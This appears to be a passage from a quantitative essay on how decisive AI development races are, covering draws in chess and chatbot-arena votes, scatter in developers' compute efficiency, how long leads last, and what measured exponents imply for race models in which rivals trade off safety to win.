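If the rivals replay draws, the contest's exponent is the one from decisive games, which is 1 in this example. Replays take time, though, and these rivals would need 2.4 games on average to produce a winner. If they split the prize after a draw, the exponent is 0.40, the same as on the Elo plot. If nobody gets the prize after a draw, A is still twice as likely to win as B, but doubling its strength adds only 8 percentage points to its chance, compared with 17 when draws are replayed.

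A rule that lets the current holder keep the prize favours incumbents far more than any plausible value of r does. Under such a rule, a challenger would need about 11 times the holder's strength for an even chance of winning the prize. An AI company has much the same protection if its customers switch only when a rival is clearly better.

### Chess programs with more time to think

Computer chess shows how badly draws can distort a measurement of r. When Hippke repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8, the first halving lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points and the last by 335. A 14-point lead means that one side wins about four more games than it loses in every hundred. It could win 52 and lose 48, or win four and draw the other 96. The small difference therefore doesn't by itself show that extra search had almost stopped helping by the time the program examined 17.5 million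 positions per move.

| Share of games drawn | Wins and losses per 100 games | r in decisive games |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 and 48 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 27 and 23 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 12 and 8 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 7 and 3 | 1.23 |
| 95% | 4.5 and 0.5 | 3.21 |

At a draw rate of 90%, doubling the thinking time would help as much in decisive games as doubling the training compute does in Hex. Top programs often draw around nine games in ten when they start from balanced positions. Draws could therefore explain part of the bend in Hippke's curve, but they could explain all of it only if the draw rate were nearly 95% at the longest thinking times. A test that doubles thinking time at successive time controls should report draws along with Elo gains, because the gains alone can't show whether r has fallen.

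Draws also increase the number of games a test needs. At a 90% draw rate, a tester needs ten times as many games to detect the same odds in decisive games as with no draws. For this reason, Stockfish's developers start their test games from unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage. A program can make a small mistake in a balanced position and still draw, but the same mistake often changes the result when the position is on the border between a win and a draw. Each pair of programs plays every opening twice, swapping sides, so neither benefits overall.

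The choice of openings can therefore change r without any change to the programs. If equally strong programs draw 90% of games from balanced openings and the Rao-Kupper formula holds, the Elo gap between two similar programs is 19% of the gap in their underlying strength. Switching to openings from which the favoured side wins half the time raises the Elo gap to 51% of the gap in strength and makes r 2.7 times as large. Chess exponents measured with different sets of openings aren't comparable, even for the same program on the same hardware.

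### Agents that reach perfect play

In the AlphaZero studies, the curves flatten instead because the games are small enough for the best agents to run out of things to learn. Jones checked this by playing his best agents against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on Hex boards up to nine by nine. Over 128 games each, the agents were about even with MoHex.

A line fitted through such a plateau underestimates r. If ratings rise by 500 points per tenfold increase in compute over three orders of magnitude and then stay flat over a fourth, the average slope is 375, and r comes out as 0.94 instead of 1.25. Jones avoided this by fitting the climb and the plateaus as separate pieces of one curve, so his slope describes only the climb.

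Neumann and Gros dealt with the skill ceiling in Connect Four by excluding the agents with the largest networks from the fit for network size. They compared every agent with a program that solves the game, and the excluded agents were within ten Elo points of it. At that gap, the solver could expect to score at most 51.4% against them.

The evidence for a ceiling is a little weaker in Pentago, because Neumann and Gros had to build their own benchmark player and it may be slightly below perfect play. They gave their best agent ten times the usual search and restricted its first 17 plies (single moves by either side) to moves that a database lists as optimal, but it chose its later moves by search alone. The largest agents came close to the benchmark's level and ratings stopped rising with network size, so they excluded the largest size here as well.

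A flat curve near the ceiling can hide real differences. With perfect play the first player always wins Hex, so two perfect agents that take turns going first split their games evenly. Suppose A loses 1% of the games it should win and B loses 2%. A then wins 50.5% of all games, a lead of 3 or 4 Elo points. But if we treat each pair of games as one match and a 1–1 split as a draw, A wins about twice as many matches as B. The advantage disappears completely only when both agents stop making mistakes.

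AI research has no known equivalent of perfect play, so plateaus in board games don't imply that an AI race will plateau too. But plateaus do matter for particular products. If a task has a best possible answer and several developers' systems already find it, extra compute won't help any of them win customers for that task.

### Votes that name no winner

Arena's voters can say that two answers are equally good, or that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters picked a winner in 64.3% of these, called a tie in 18.7% and chose "both are bad" in 17.0%. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% to 40% of votes were draws in each of three Arena datasets, which covered text, search and images.

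According to Tang and colleagues, Arena scores a draw as one win and one loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. Chen and colleagues do the same with "both are bad" votes in their own ratings, counting each as half a win for each side. Under the rule for near-equal rivals, a chatbot r of 0.2 from expected scores corresponds to about 0.31 in votes with a winner, and the range of 0.1 to 0.35 becomes 0.16 to 0.54.

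Even the top of that range is slightly below the Connect Four figure, which has not been corrected for draws. Ties therefore explain only part of the low exponent for chatbots. The correction for ties is independent of the one for careless voters, because a voter who picks a side at random still names a winner. If a fifth of the decisive votes were random, correcting for them would raise the exponent from 0.31 to 0.39.

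The two kinds of vote have different causes. Chen and colleagues suppose that each voter has a minimum standard and votes "both are bad" if neither answer meets it. To test whether that standard changes over time, they kept only pairs of models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised not to update. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

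Neither harder prompts nor hidden changes to the models seems to have caused this. After adjusting for the type of prompt and conversation, the rise was 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts alone it was 1.30. It also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. People who voted for the first time in 2024 were harsher than first-time voters in 2023, presumably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws.

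In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that weren't ties) stayed the same, but the share of all votes that were decisive fell by about 2 percentage points a month. If that share fell from 71% to 56% between January and August, the Elo gap between two unchanged models shrank by about a fifth. An r calculated from their scores would have dropped by the same proportion, for example from 0.25 to 0.20.

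### Whether a tie means equal skill

Counting a tie as half a win pulls two models' ratings together. This makes sense if ties come mostly from evenly matched models, but when most come from easy questions, a tie contains little information about the models and counting it this way only shrinks the gap between their ratings.

Tang and colleagues favour the explanation that draws come from easy questions. They went through each dataset in order, predicting each vote from the current ratings before updating them. Predictions improved when they skipped the update after a draw, by 1.1% on average for the Bradley-Terry method and 3.0% for Elo. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones.

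The improvement is small, since 1.1% of an accuracy near 50% is about half a percentage point. It is also weak evidence about r, which depends on the size of the rating gap, because accuracy depends mainly on which model is rated higher.

Their other evidence is that the gap between two models' ratings hardly predicts a draw. Draws were less likely, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps. This is weak evidence against the idea that draws come from equal skill, because Davidson's formula predicts almost the same thing. If equals draw 35% of the time, the formula makes draws only 4% less likely when one model is twice as strong as the other, and 9% less likely when it is three times as strong. Arena's models are too close in strength for the formula to predict a much larger drop.

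Lee (2026) provides evidence the other way in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finding that ties are concentrated among pairs of models with nearly equal win rates. He leaves ties out of his main analysis and reports that counting them makes the differences between models look smaller. He also warns against assuming that two models are equal because their results are close. A model that wins 56% of decisive votes needs about 730 such votes for a 90% chance of a statistically significant lead, and many pairs receive fewer.

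Both accounts are probably partly right. Almost any two competent models will tie on an easy question, and two similar models will also tie on somewhat harder ones. When measuring r, it is safest to publish two exponents, one counting ties as half a win and one excluding them. The first suits a market where indifferent customers split evenly between two products, and the second suits a contest that continues until someone is clearly ahead.

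### Why the leaders are so close

On the text leaderboard that Arena published on 22 November 2026, only 26 points separate first place from tenth, and fifth to tenth place are within 6 points of one another. This bunching could mean that models are approaching a ceiling, where a fitted slope would be too low.

*Polyrating* (2024) points out that ratings only compare models with one another, so a leaderboard won't show if every model is bad at a task. Ten excellent models and ten mediocre ones can have equally bunched ratings, so bunching alone doesn't show whether the models are near a skill ceiling.

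*I tried to plot AGI on the Chatbot Arena Elo scale*, a hobby project by a programmer who posts as endolith, tries to add an absolute limit to the scale by inventing an ideal model. The ideal model ties with both real models when a voter declares a tie, and beats both when a voter says both are bad. A language model wrote the project's code, so I use only the idea here. Applying the same rule to the vote shares from Chen and colleagues would put the ideal model about 180 points above an average one.

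This limit is unstable because it depends on the share of "both are bad" votes. If that share rises from 15.5% to 23.3% and ties stay at 19%, the ideal model's lead grows from 168 points to 215 without any change in the real models. The method also ignores every vote in which the voter picked a winner, although the winning answer may have been far from ideal.

A better approach is to ask what else should be true under each explanation.

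| Explanation for the bunching | Gaps on harder questions | Gaps with expert judges | A model with far more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders have similar skill | stay small | stay small | pulls ahead |
| The questions are too easy | widen | stay small | pulls ahead only on harder questions |
| Voters can't judge the answers | stay small | widen | pulls ahead only with expert judges |
| There is no more skill to gain | stay small | stay small | doesn't pull ahead |

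A ceiling on skill is the least likely explanation. The top score rose by about 70 points in the year to November 2026, which couldn't happen if the leading models had no room to improve. Voters were also still rejecting both answers about a fifth of the time in August 2024, when Chen and colleagues' data end, even though an average model from then would have had an expected score of 78% against an average model from May 2023.

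Easy questions don't seem to be the main cause either. On Arena's board for software and IT prompts, the leader is only 1 point ahead of the runner-up, compared with 7 points overall. Only the gaps within a board are informative, because *Polyrating* shows that scores from different Arena categories aren't comparable if each category fixes the same old model at the same score. The higher top score on the software board, 1,549 compared with 1,527 overall, therefore doesn't mean the models are better at software. Software prompts may not be hard enough for this test, though, since many people ask for simple scripts.

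Lee argues that carefully chosen questions widen the gaps between models, but his own figures don't clearly support this. Among pairs with many votes, the better model typically wins 82% of decisive votes on Arena and 79% on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions. The two benchmarks compare different pairs of models, which could explain why the gap isn't wider on MT-Bench.

It is harder to rule out that voters struggle to tell the best answers apart. The stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady in 2024, so voters hadn't become worse at distinguishing the same older models. But that doesn't show whether they can distinguish the far better answers of 2026, particularly on technical subjects. The most useful check would be to have experts and ordinary voters judge the same pairs of answers, on questions where a mistake is hard to notice.

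The top ten models may score close together even without a skill ceiling, because r is low and their developers have similar compute budgets. They come from three companies, and models from the same company probably share much of their training. The best models from Google, Meta and Anthropic score 1,527, 1,512 and 1,507. At an r of 0.2, doubling compute adds 24 points, so companies with equally good methods should score within 24 points of each other if their training compute differs by less than a factor of two.

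A skill ceiling at the top of the leaderboard also cannot explain the low r. Much of the evidence for the low r comes from the Llama 3.1 models, which all scored more than 250 points below the current leader, too far down for such a ceiling to flatten the slope. Ties and careless votes could have flattened it at that level.

Chen and colleagues suggest changing the voting to help separate these explanations. Voters would always choose the better answer, then say whether each answer was acceptable. If voters accepted both answers and split evenly between them, the question would be too easy or the difference too subtle for them. If they rejected both but still agreed on which was better, the models would have plenty of room to improve, and researchers could measure r from the voters' choices without loss from ties.

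## From winning one comparison to winning a race

At an r of 0.25, a chatbot with twice its rival's training compute wins 54% of votes. Its developer's chance of winning an AI race would be 54% only if the race contained as much luck as a single vote. Most of the luck in a vote comes from the prompt and the voter, and this comparison noise averages out over many votes. The remaining luck is in how well each developer's system turned out, which has to be measured separately.

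### What repetition removes

Suppose people vote independently and the majority decides the winner. The larger developer's expected lead in votes grows in proportion to the number of votes, n, but the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of n. With enough votes, a small edge in each vote therefore makes the larger developer nearly certain to win. The table assumes an r of 0.25 for one vote.

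| Votes | Chance of a majority with 10% more compute | Chance of a majority with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 101 | 55% | 81% |
| 1,001 | 65% | 99.7% |
| 10,001 | 88% | over 99.99% |

For small leads in compute, there is a simple rule:

r for a majority of n votes ≈ 0.8 × √n × r for one vote

Deciding a contest by majority vote over 101 comparisons multiplies the exponent by eight, from 0.25 to 2, and using 1,001 comparisons multiplies it by 25. An exponent for a contest therefore means little unless we know how many comparisons decide it.

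The votes have to be independent. If 1,001 people vote on the same 20 prompts, and the prompt largely decides which answer is better, the result is about as reliable as 20 votes. Someone also has to pool the votes before awarding the prize. If each customer tries both chatbots once and keeps the one that gave the better answer, the larger developer gets 54% of a million customers, and adding more customers doesn't change that share. The larger developer gets nearly the whole market only if customers test both chatbots many times, or if they all follow the same leaderboard.

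### Luck in how a system turns out

Even with unlimited votes, a developer with more compute can have the weaker system. To work out how often, write S for the scaling slope, in Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, and suppose that

skill = a + S × log₁₀(compute) + e

where e is the developer's luck. Assume that e follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and that rivals' luck is independent. If A has k times B's compute, then

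A's skill − B's skill = S × log₁₀(k) + (e_A − e_B)

The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A has the better system whenever the right-hand side is positive, so

probability that A leads = Φ(S × log₁₀(k) / (√2 × σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With S at 100 points, σ at 40 and k at 2, the expected gap is 30 points and its standard deviation is 57. A leads about 70% of the time. The slope of 100 is the same one that gives 54% for a single vote.

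| σ (Elo points) | 10% more compute | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute | r for the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 98% | over 99.99% | 4.9 |
| 20 | 56% | 86% | 99.98% | 2.5 |
| 40 | 53% | 70% | 96% | 1.2 |
| 80 | 51% | 60% | 81% | 0.6 |
| 160 | 51% | 55% | 67% | 0.3 |

The last column gives the exponent, about 0.49 × S/σ, of the ratio-form contest that best matches the formula when the rivals are nearly equal. The exponent for a single vote is S/400, so the two are equal only if σ is about 196 Elo points, whatever the slope. On Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026, that is most of the gap between the best model and an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM. Developers with the same compute and access to the same published research are very unlikely to differ that much, so a race should be more decisive than a vote.

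Because only the ratio of S to σ matters, many of the distortions in leaderboard scores cancel out. If careless voters shrink every Elo gap by a fifth, both the slope and the scatter shrink by a fifth, and the chance of leading stays the same. Ties have nearly the same effect. If S and σ are measured on the same scale, there is no need to know how noisy that scale's comparisons are.

More rivals make it harder to have the best system. With S at 100 and σ at 40, a developer with twice the compute of each of four equal rivals would beat any one of them 70% of the time, but would have the best system of the five only 41% of the time.

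### How large the scatter is

To estimate σ, one can fit a line to skill against log compute and measure how far developers fall from it. The best published residuals come from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It models the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, as a function of training compute, release period and developer. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79.

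The regression left a lot of variation unexplained. Among models from ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If these efficiencies follow a lognormal distribution, their standard deviation is 0.63 orders of magnitude of compute, which is the value of σ/S that the formula needs. The formula then implies that a developer with twice the compute leads 63% of the time, and one with ten times the compute leads 87% of the time.

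This estimate leaves out lasting differences between developers, because the regression removes them. Someone who knows only the rivals' compute should add them back. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Including the spread of the ten developers' effects raises σ/S to about 0.78. But the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, differ by a factor of at most 2.2, which is well within the margin of error.

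Other features of the data make 0.63 too high for a race between flagship models. Many of the 809 models are small or specialised versions of a shared base model, whereas a company puts its best data and most careful work into its flagship. Developers also train several models and compete with the best one. If each developer competes with the best of five, the standard deviation falls by about a third, from 0.63 to 0.42.

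Errors in the compute figures also look like luck. Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates for large proprietary models, including one of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too high, the regression will make the model look less efficient than it is.

Two rougher estimates are much lower. The first comes from the straight-line fit by Pimpale and colleagues, which had an R² of at least 0.91. If their frontier models were spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, σ/S would be at most 0.18. This estimate is probably too low, because a frontier leaves out any developer that used a lot of compute and built a mediocre model.

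The other estimate compares models with nearly equal compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's table includes seven open-weight reasoning models from the second half of 2025, from five developers, each trained with between 4.2 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Their scores run from 140.6 to 146.6, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The leading score was then rising by about 16 points a year, so one standard deviation equals a little under two months of progress. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, σ/S would again be about 0.18. Seven models is a very small sample, and uncertainty in the index could account for much of the spread.

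| Basis for the estimate | σ/S | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute | r for the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, mathematics test | 0.89 | 59% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues, with developer effects | 0.78 | 61% | 82% | 0.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues, model effects only | 0.63 | 63% | 87% | 0.8 |
| The same, best of five models | 0.42 | 69% | 95% | 1.2 |
| Frontier fit, or seven models with equal compute | 0.18 | 88% | over 99.9% | 2.7 |

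Any estimate from 60% to 90% is therefore defensible for the probability that a developer with twice the compute leads at a given moment. Flagship models probably belong in the upper half of that range, for the reasons above. But among the 61 largest models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of only 0.47 instead of 0.79. If the scatter in log-odds is as wide there as in the full sample, a developer with twice the compute leads 58% of the time.

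These modest odds are consistent with Mertens and colleagues' main finding, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, because that finding describes models with vastly different budgets. By their figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, or 3.7 tenfold steps. A scatter of 0.63 steps is small compared with that range, but it is twice the 0.3-step gap between two rivals when one has double the other's compute.

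### From a skill gap to a lead in time

The value of being ahead depends on how long the lead lasts. Dividing a skill gap by the field's rate of improvement converts the gap into time. At the 2023 and 2024 rate of 159 Elo points a year, a 30-point gap is a lead of a little over two months. At the slower rate of about 70 points in the year to November 2026, the same gap is a lead of about five months.

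If the field improves only because effective compute grows, the slope S cancels out:

lead in years = log₁₀(k) / log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

A developer with twice its rival's compute then has a lead equal to the time it takes everyone's effective compute to double. That is about three months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and five months if it grows 5-fold. A flat Elo curve doesn't shorten the lead, because it slows the rival's Elo gains as much as it narrows the Elo gap.

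Comparing the United States and China gives a rough check on the formula. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. With 15-fold growth in effective compute, the formula predicts a US lead of almost nine months. Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months on the ECI, ranging from 4 to 14, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The agreement is encouraging, but a country's chips aren't one developer's training budget, and Chinese developers can also learn from American models.

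Converting points into months is less reliable for a particular pair of rivals, because frontier capability rises in jumps. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 ECI points and four months on average. Epoch compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart.

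Uncertainty about arrival dates affects who wins a race only if it affects the rivals differently. Forecasters may disagree by decades about when a very capable AI will arrive, but if the goal turns out to be harder than expected, every developer is delayed and the order of arrival stays the same. A delayed data centre or a failed training run at one developer can change the order. In the example with S at 100 and σ at 40, each developer's luck amounts to about three months of progress at 159 points a year. If schedules add another six months of independent uncertainty for each developer, the chance that the developer with twice the compute arrives first falls from 70% to 59%.

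Arriving first may not win the race if the lead is short. A one-week lead probably gives a developer little, while a one-year lead might let it build a much stronger successor or sign up most of the customers. The next table uses the same example without the extra delays and varies the lead needed to win.

| Lead needed to win | Larger developer wins | Smaller developer wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
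| Any lead | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 months | 43% | 11% | 46% |
| 6 months | 19% | 3% | 78% |
| 12 months | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% |

A longer requirement makes a winner less likely, but it increases the larger developer's share of the races that someone wins. In those races, its odds against the smaller developer rise from 2.4 to 1 with no requirement to about 7 to 1 with a six-month requirement, and the exponent rises from 1.2 to 2.9. The same compute can therefore seem more or less decisive, depending on whether one counts races without a winner.

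Nobody knows how long a lead has to be to win the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. In one case, a leader that secretly breaks the agreement wins after 12 months of full-speed progress. Gan assumed the 12-month figure, and it applies when the rival has stopped. Getting 12 months ahead of a rival that is still racing is much harder.

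### What turnover at the top can tell

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but that 17 models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these later leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. If a small advantage in compute settled races, one might instead expect the same developer to stay in front.

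The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times. The lead passed between companies less often than that, because some models were replaced by others from the same company. At OpenAI, o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI was a fairly stable leader among developers, holding first place from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

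Some of the lead changes may not be real. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new lead, even one well within the margin of error, and old scores shift slightly when it recalculates the index. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro back in front, 161.3 to 161.0. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that allows direct comparisons between models, which should make it easier to tell a real change from noise.

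Unless the rivals' compute differs substantially, even real turnover between model generations isn't evidence of a low r, meaning that luck matters more than compute. Two rivals with equal compute would each lead half the time even if r were very high. At an r of 10, a developer with 5% more compute than its rival still loses 38% of the time.

Release timing can make the lead change hands even when luck plays no part. Suppose developer A is always two months ahead of developer B internally, and each releases a model every six months. If B's releases fall halfway between A's, A's latest public model is three months old whenever B releases one, so B's new model is better by one month of progress. B then leads the public ranking until A's next release. The public lead therefore changes four times a year, even though A is always ahead internally.

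Comparing models released at about the same time avoids this problem. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a rival to the ECI. On Arena's text leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon was first that month and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth. When the order of two new models depends on the test, the gap between them is probably small. But without knowing their training compute, we can't tell whether they had similar compute budgets or whether a larger budget brought little improvement.

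The most informative cases are upsets in which the winner used much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released a month later, with 6.6 × 10^25, about an eighth as much. GPT-5 still scored higher on the ECI, with 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.1. An upset that large should happen 6% of the time if σ/S is 0.40 and 16% of the time if it is 0.63, so this one favours a fairly wide scatter. But Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, and a single pair chosen because it is striking can't establish how wide the scatter is.

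A fair test would be to list every pair of flagship models that rivals released within a month or two of each other and count how often the model with more compute scored higher. Fifty such pairs with known compute would give a usable estimate of σ/S.

### Luck that lasts

A race takes several generations of models, so it matters whether a developer's luck carries over from one to the next. If luck is independent in each generation, it averages out much as comparison noise does, and the developer with more compute becomes more likely to lead on average as generations accumulate. But an advantage that comes from a developer's staff and methods persists across generations. In Mertens and colleagues' data, most of the scatter is specific to individual models rather than developers, which suggests that much of a developer's luck is temporary.

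Temporary luck can still have permanent effects. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests made up of a series of battles, such as lawsuits with many rulings. It describes a discouragement effect, in which a chance early win makes the trailing side try less hard because its prospects are worse.

A best-of-three contest between equals shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each battle follows the ratio form with an exponent of 1, and both sides choose how much to spend. If both kept spending equally, the winner of the first battle would win the contest 75% of the time. But the leader needs only one more win and the other side needs two, so the leader has three times as much to gain from the second battle. The leader therefore spends three times as much and wins that battle 75% of the time, which raises its chance of winning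 the contest to 87.5%.

The effect depends on the rules of the contest. In a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting far enough ahead, Deng and colleagues show that a growing lead makes the leader almost certain to win the remaining battles, even when many remain. If events can wipe out a lead, for example because the contest sometimes returns to its starting point, both sides keep trying. A new training method that made older expertise worthless would have that effect on an AI race. The kind of contest AI development resembles could matter more than the exponent for any single generation.

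### Copying and growing compute

Rivals also copy one another. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and also closes about 11% of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, so the gap can't grow forever. If the leader gains 13 Elo points a month and the follower's own research produces 80% as much, the gap stops growing at about 25 points, or two months of the leader's progress, because copying then offsets the leader's faster research.

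Copying spreads lucky discoveries as well as the benefits of compute. If it shrinks the leads from both in the same proportion, the same developer is ahead, but by less. In the earlier example, if copying halved every gap, a developer with twice the compute would still lead 70% of the time, but the chance that either side ever got six months ahead would fall from 22% to about 1%.

A follower that relies on copying may also be further behind than its lag suggests. Gan's follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less to copy as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. With as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

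Success works in the opposite direction from copying if it brings in money for more chips. A simple model gives each developer one unit of compute to begin with, and awards another unit to whichever has the better system in each generation. The chance of winning a generation follows the ratio form with exponent r. In the long run:

- If r is below 1, the developers' shares of compute approach equality, because the smaller one wins more often than its share would suggest.
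- If r is exactly 1, the shares settle at a random level. Half the time, one developer ends up with more than three quarters of the compute.
- If r is above 1, one developer eventually wins every generation, and early luck largely decides which.

In this model, an exponent of 0.25, taken from single votes, would predict a race that evens out. The exponents for developers range from about 0.6 to 2.7, which is consistent with either a lasting balance or a monopoly. Applying the vote exponent to a race could therefore get the kind of outcome wrong, as well as the odds.

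The sums are large enough for this feedback to matter. thezvi's *AI #190* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. That figure doesn't show that having the best model produced the revenue. Developers can also buy chips with investors' money, and a company such as Google can pay for them from its other businesses, no matter how its models rank.

Because compute is growing rapidly, old advantages also fade unless the leader keeps renewing them. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If that pace continues, the next nine months will add about as much capacity as the industry has ever installed. A developer with half its rival's compute could then catch up in that time by getting two thirds of the capacity the two of them add.

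## What the estimates imply for models of AI races

Researchers use models of AI races to study how much safety rivals will give up to win. The answer depends heavily on decisiveness, and most modellers have had to pick a value for it. Using a measured exponent instead can change a model's conclusions, even about whether a lead in compute increases or reduces safety.

### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's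 success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

Without luck, the team with the highest score wins the whole prize, however small the margin, so evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities keep cutting safety to outscore one another until none is left. If one team is ahead in capability, its safety in equilibrium equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

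Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give a probability of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The probability is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each team knows both teams' capabilities.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same score, which they call performance, for a race between two states. They replace the certain winner with a difference-form contest:

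probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's performance − B's performance)))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin flip, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the race without luck.

How well their work supports the finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous depends on what states know about capabilities. They prove that risk, wherever it isn't zero, rises with m when states know nobody's capability or only their own. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of that case, risk rises steeply with m and then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

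Luck also changes how information affects danger. Public knowledge is now more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is high. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the more dangerous condition changes at m = 6. Two states that know they are level have the strongest reason to cut corners, because extra performance improves their chances most when the race is close, but this incentive weakens quickly as m falls. Under private knowledge, the danger comes mostly from weak states that suspect they are behind, and lowering m restrains them less.

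Their historical example of the second danger is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4.

### Turning r into m

If performance is the natural logarithm of compute, the formula above becomes the ratio form and m equals r. With base-10 logarithms, m is 2.3 times r. If performance is raw compute, no single conversion exists, because the same m implies a larger r at larger budgets.

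Performance in this model has none of these units. Safety runs from 0 to 1 and comes straight off capability, so one unit of performance is whatever a state gains by abandoning safety altogether. Let G be the multiple of effective compute that would bring the same gain. Then

m = r × ln G

The switch at m = 6 requires an r of 2.6 if abandoning safety is worth a tenfold increase in compute (G = 10), and an r of 1.3 if it is worth a hundredfold increase. The board-game exponents are all below 2.6, as is nearly all of the range from 0.6 to 2.7 estimated for developers, so public knowledge would usually be safer with G at 10. But nobody seems to have measured G, and the switch moves if the spread of capabilities differs from the one in the example. With G at 10, a μ of 1.44 means that the strongest possible state has about 28 times the compute of the weakest.

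The next table gives the model's probability of disaster for two states that know each other's compute, with enmity at 0.9 and G at 10.

| r | m | Equal compute | One state has 5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 1.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4% | 8% |
| 1.25 | 2.9 | 23% | 12% |
| 2.7 | 6.2 | 64% | 33% |
| No luck | no limit | 100% | 22% |

In a very decisive race, a large lead makes everyone safer, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win. In a less decisive race, with r = 1, a large lead doubles the risk instead. Two states with equal compute are then almost fully safe, because the result depends so much on luck. A state with a fifth of its rival's compute probably won't win, so the safety of its own AI seldom matters to it, and it gives up about 30% of that safety to improve its odds of winning.

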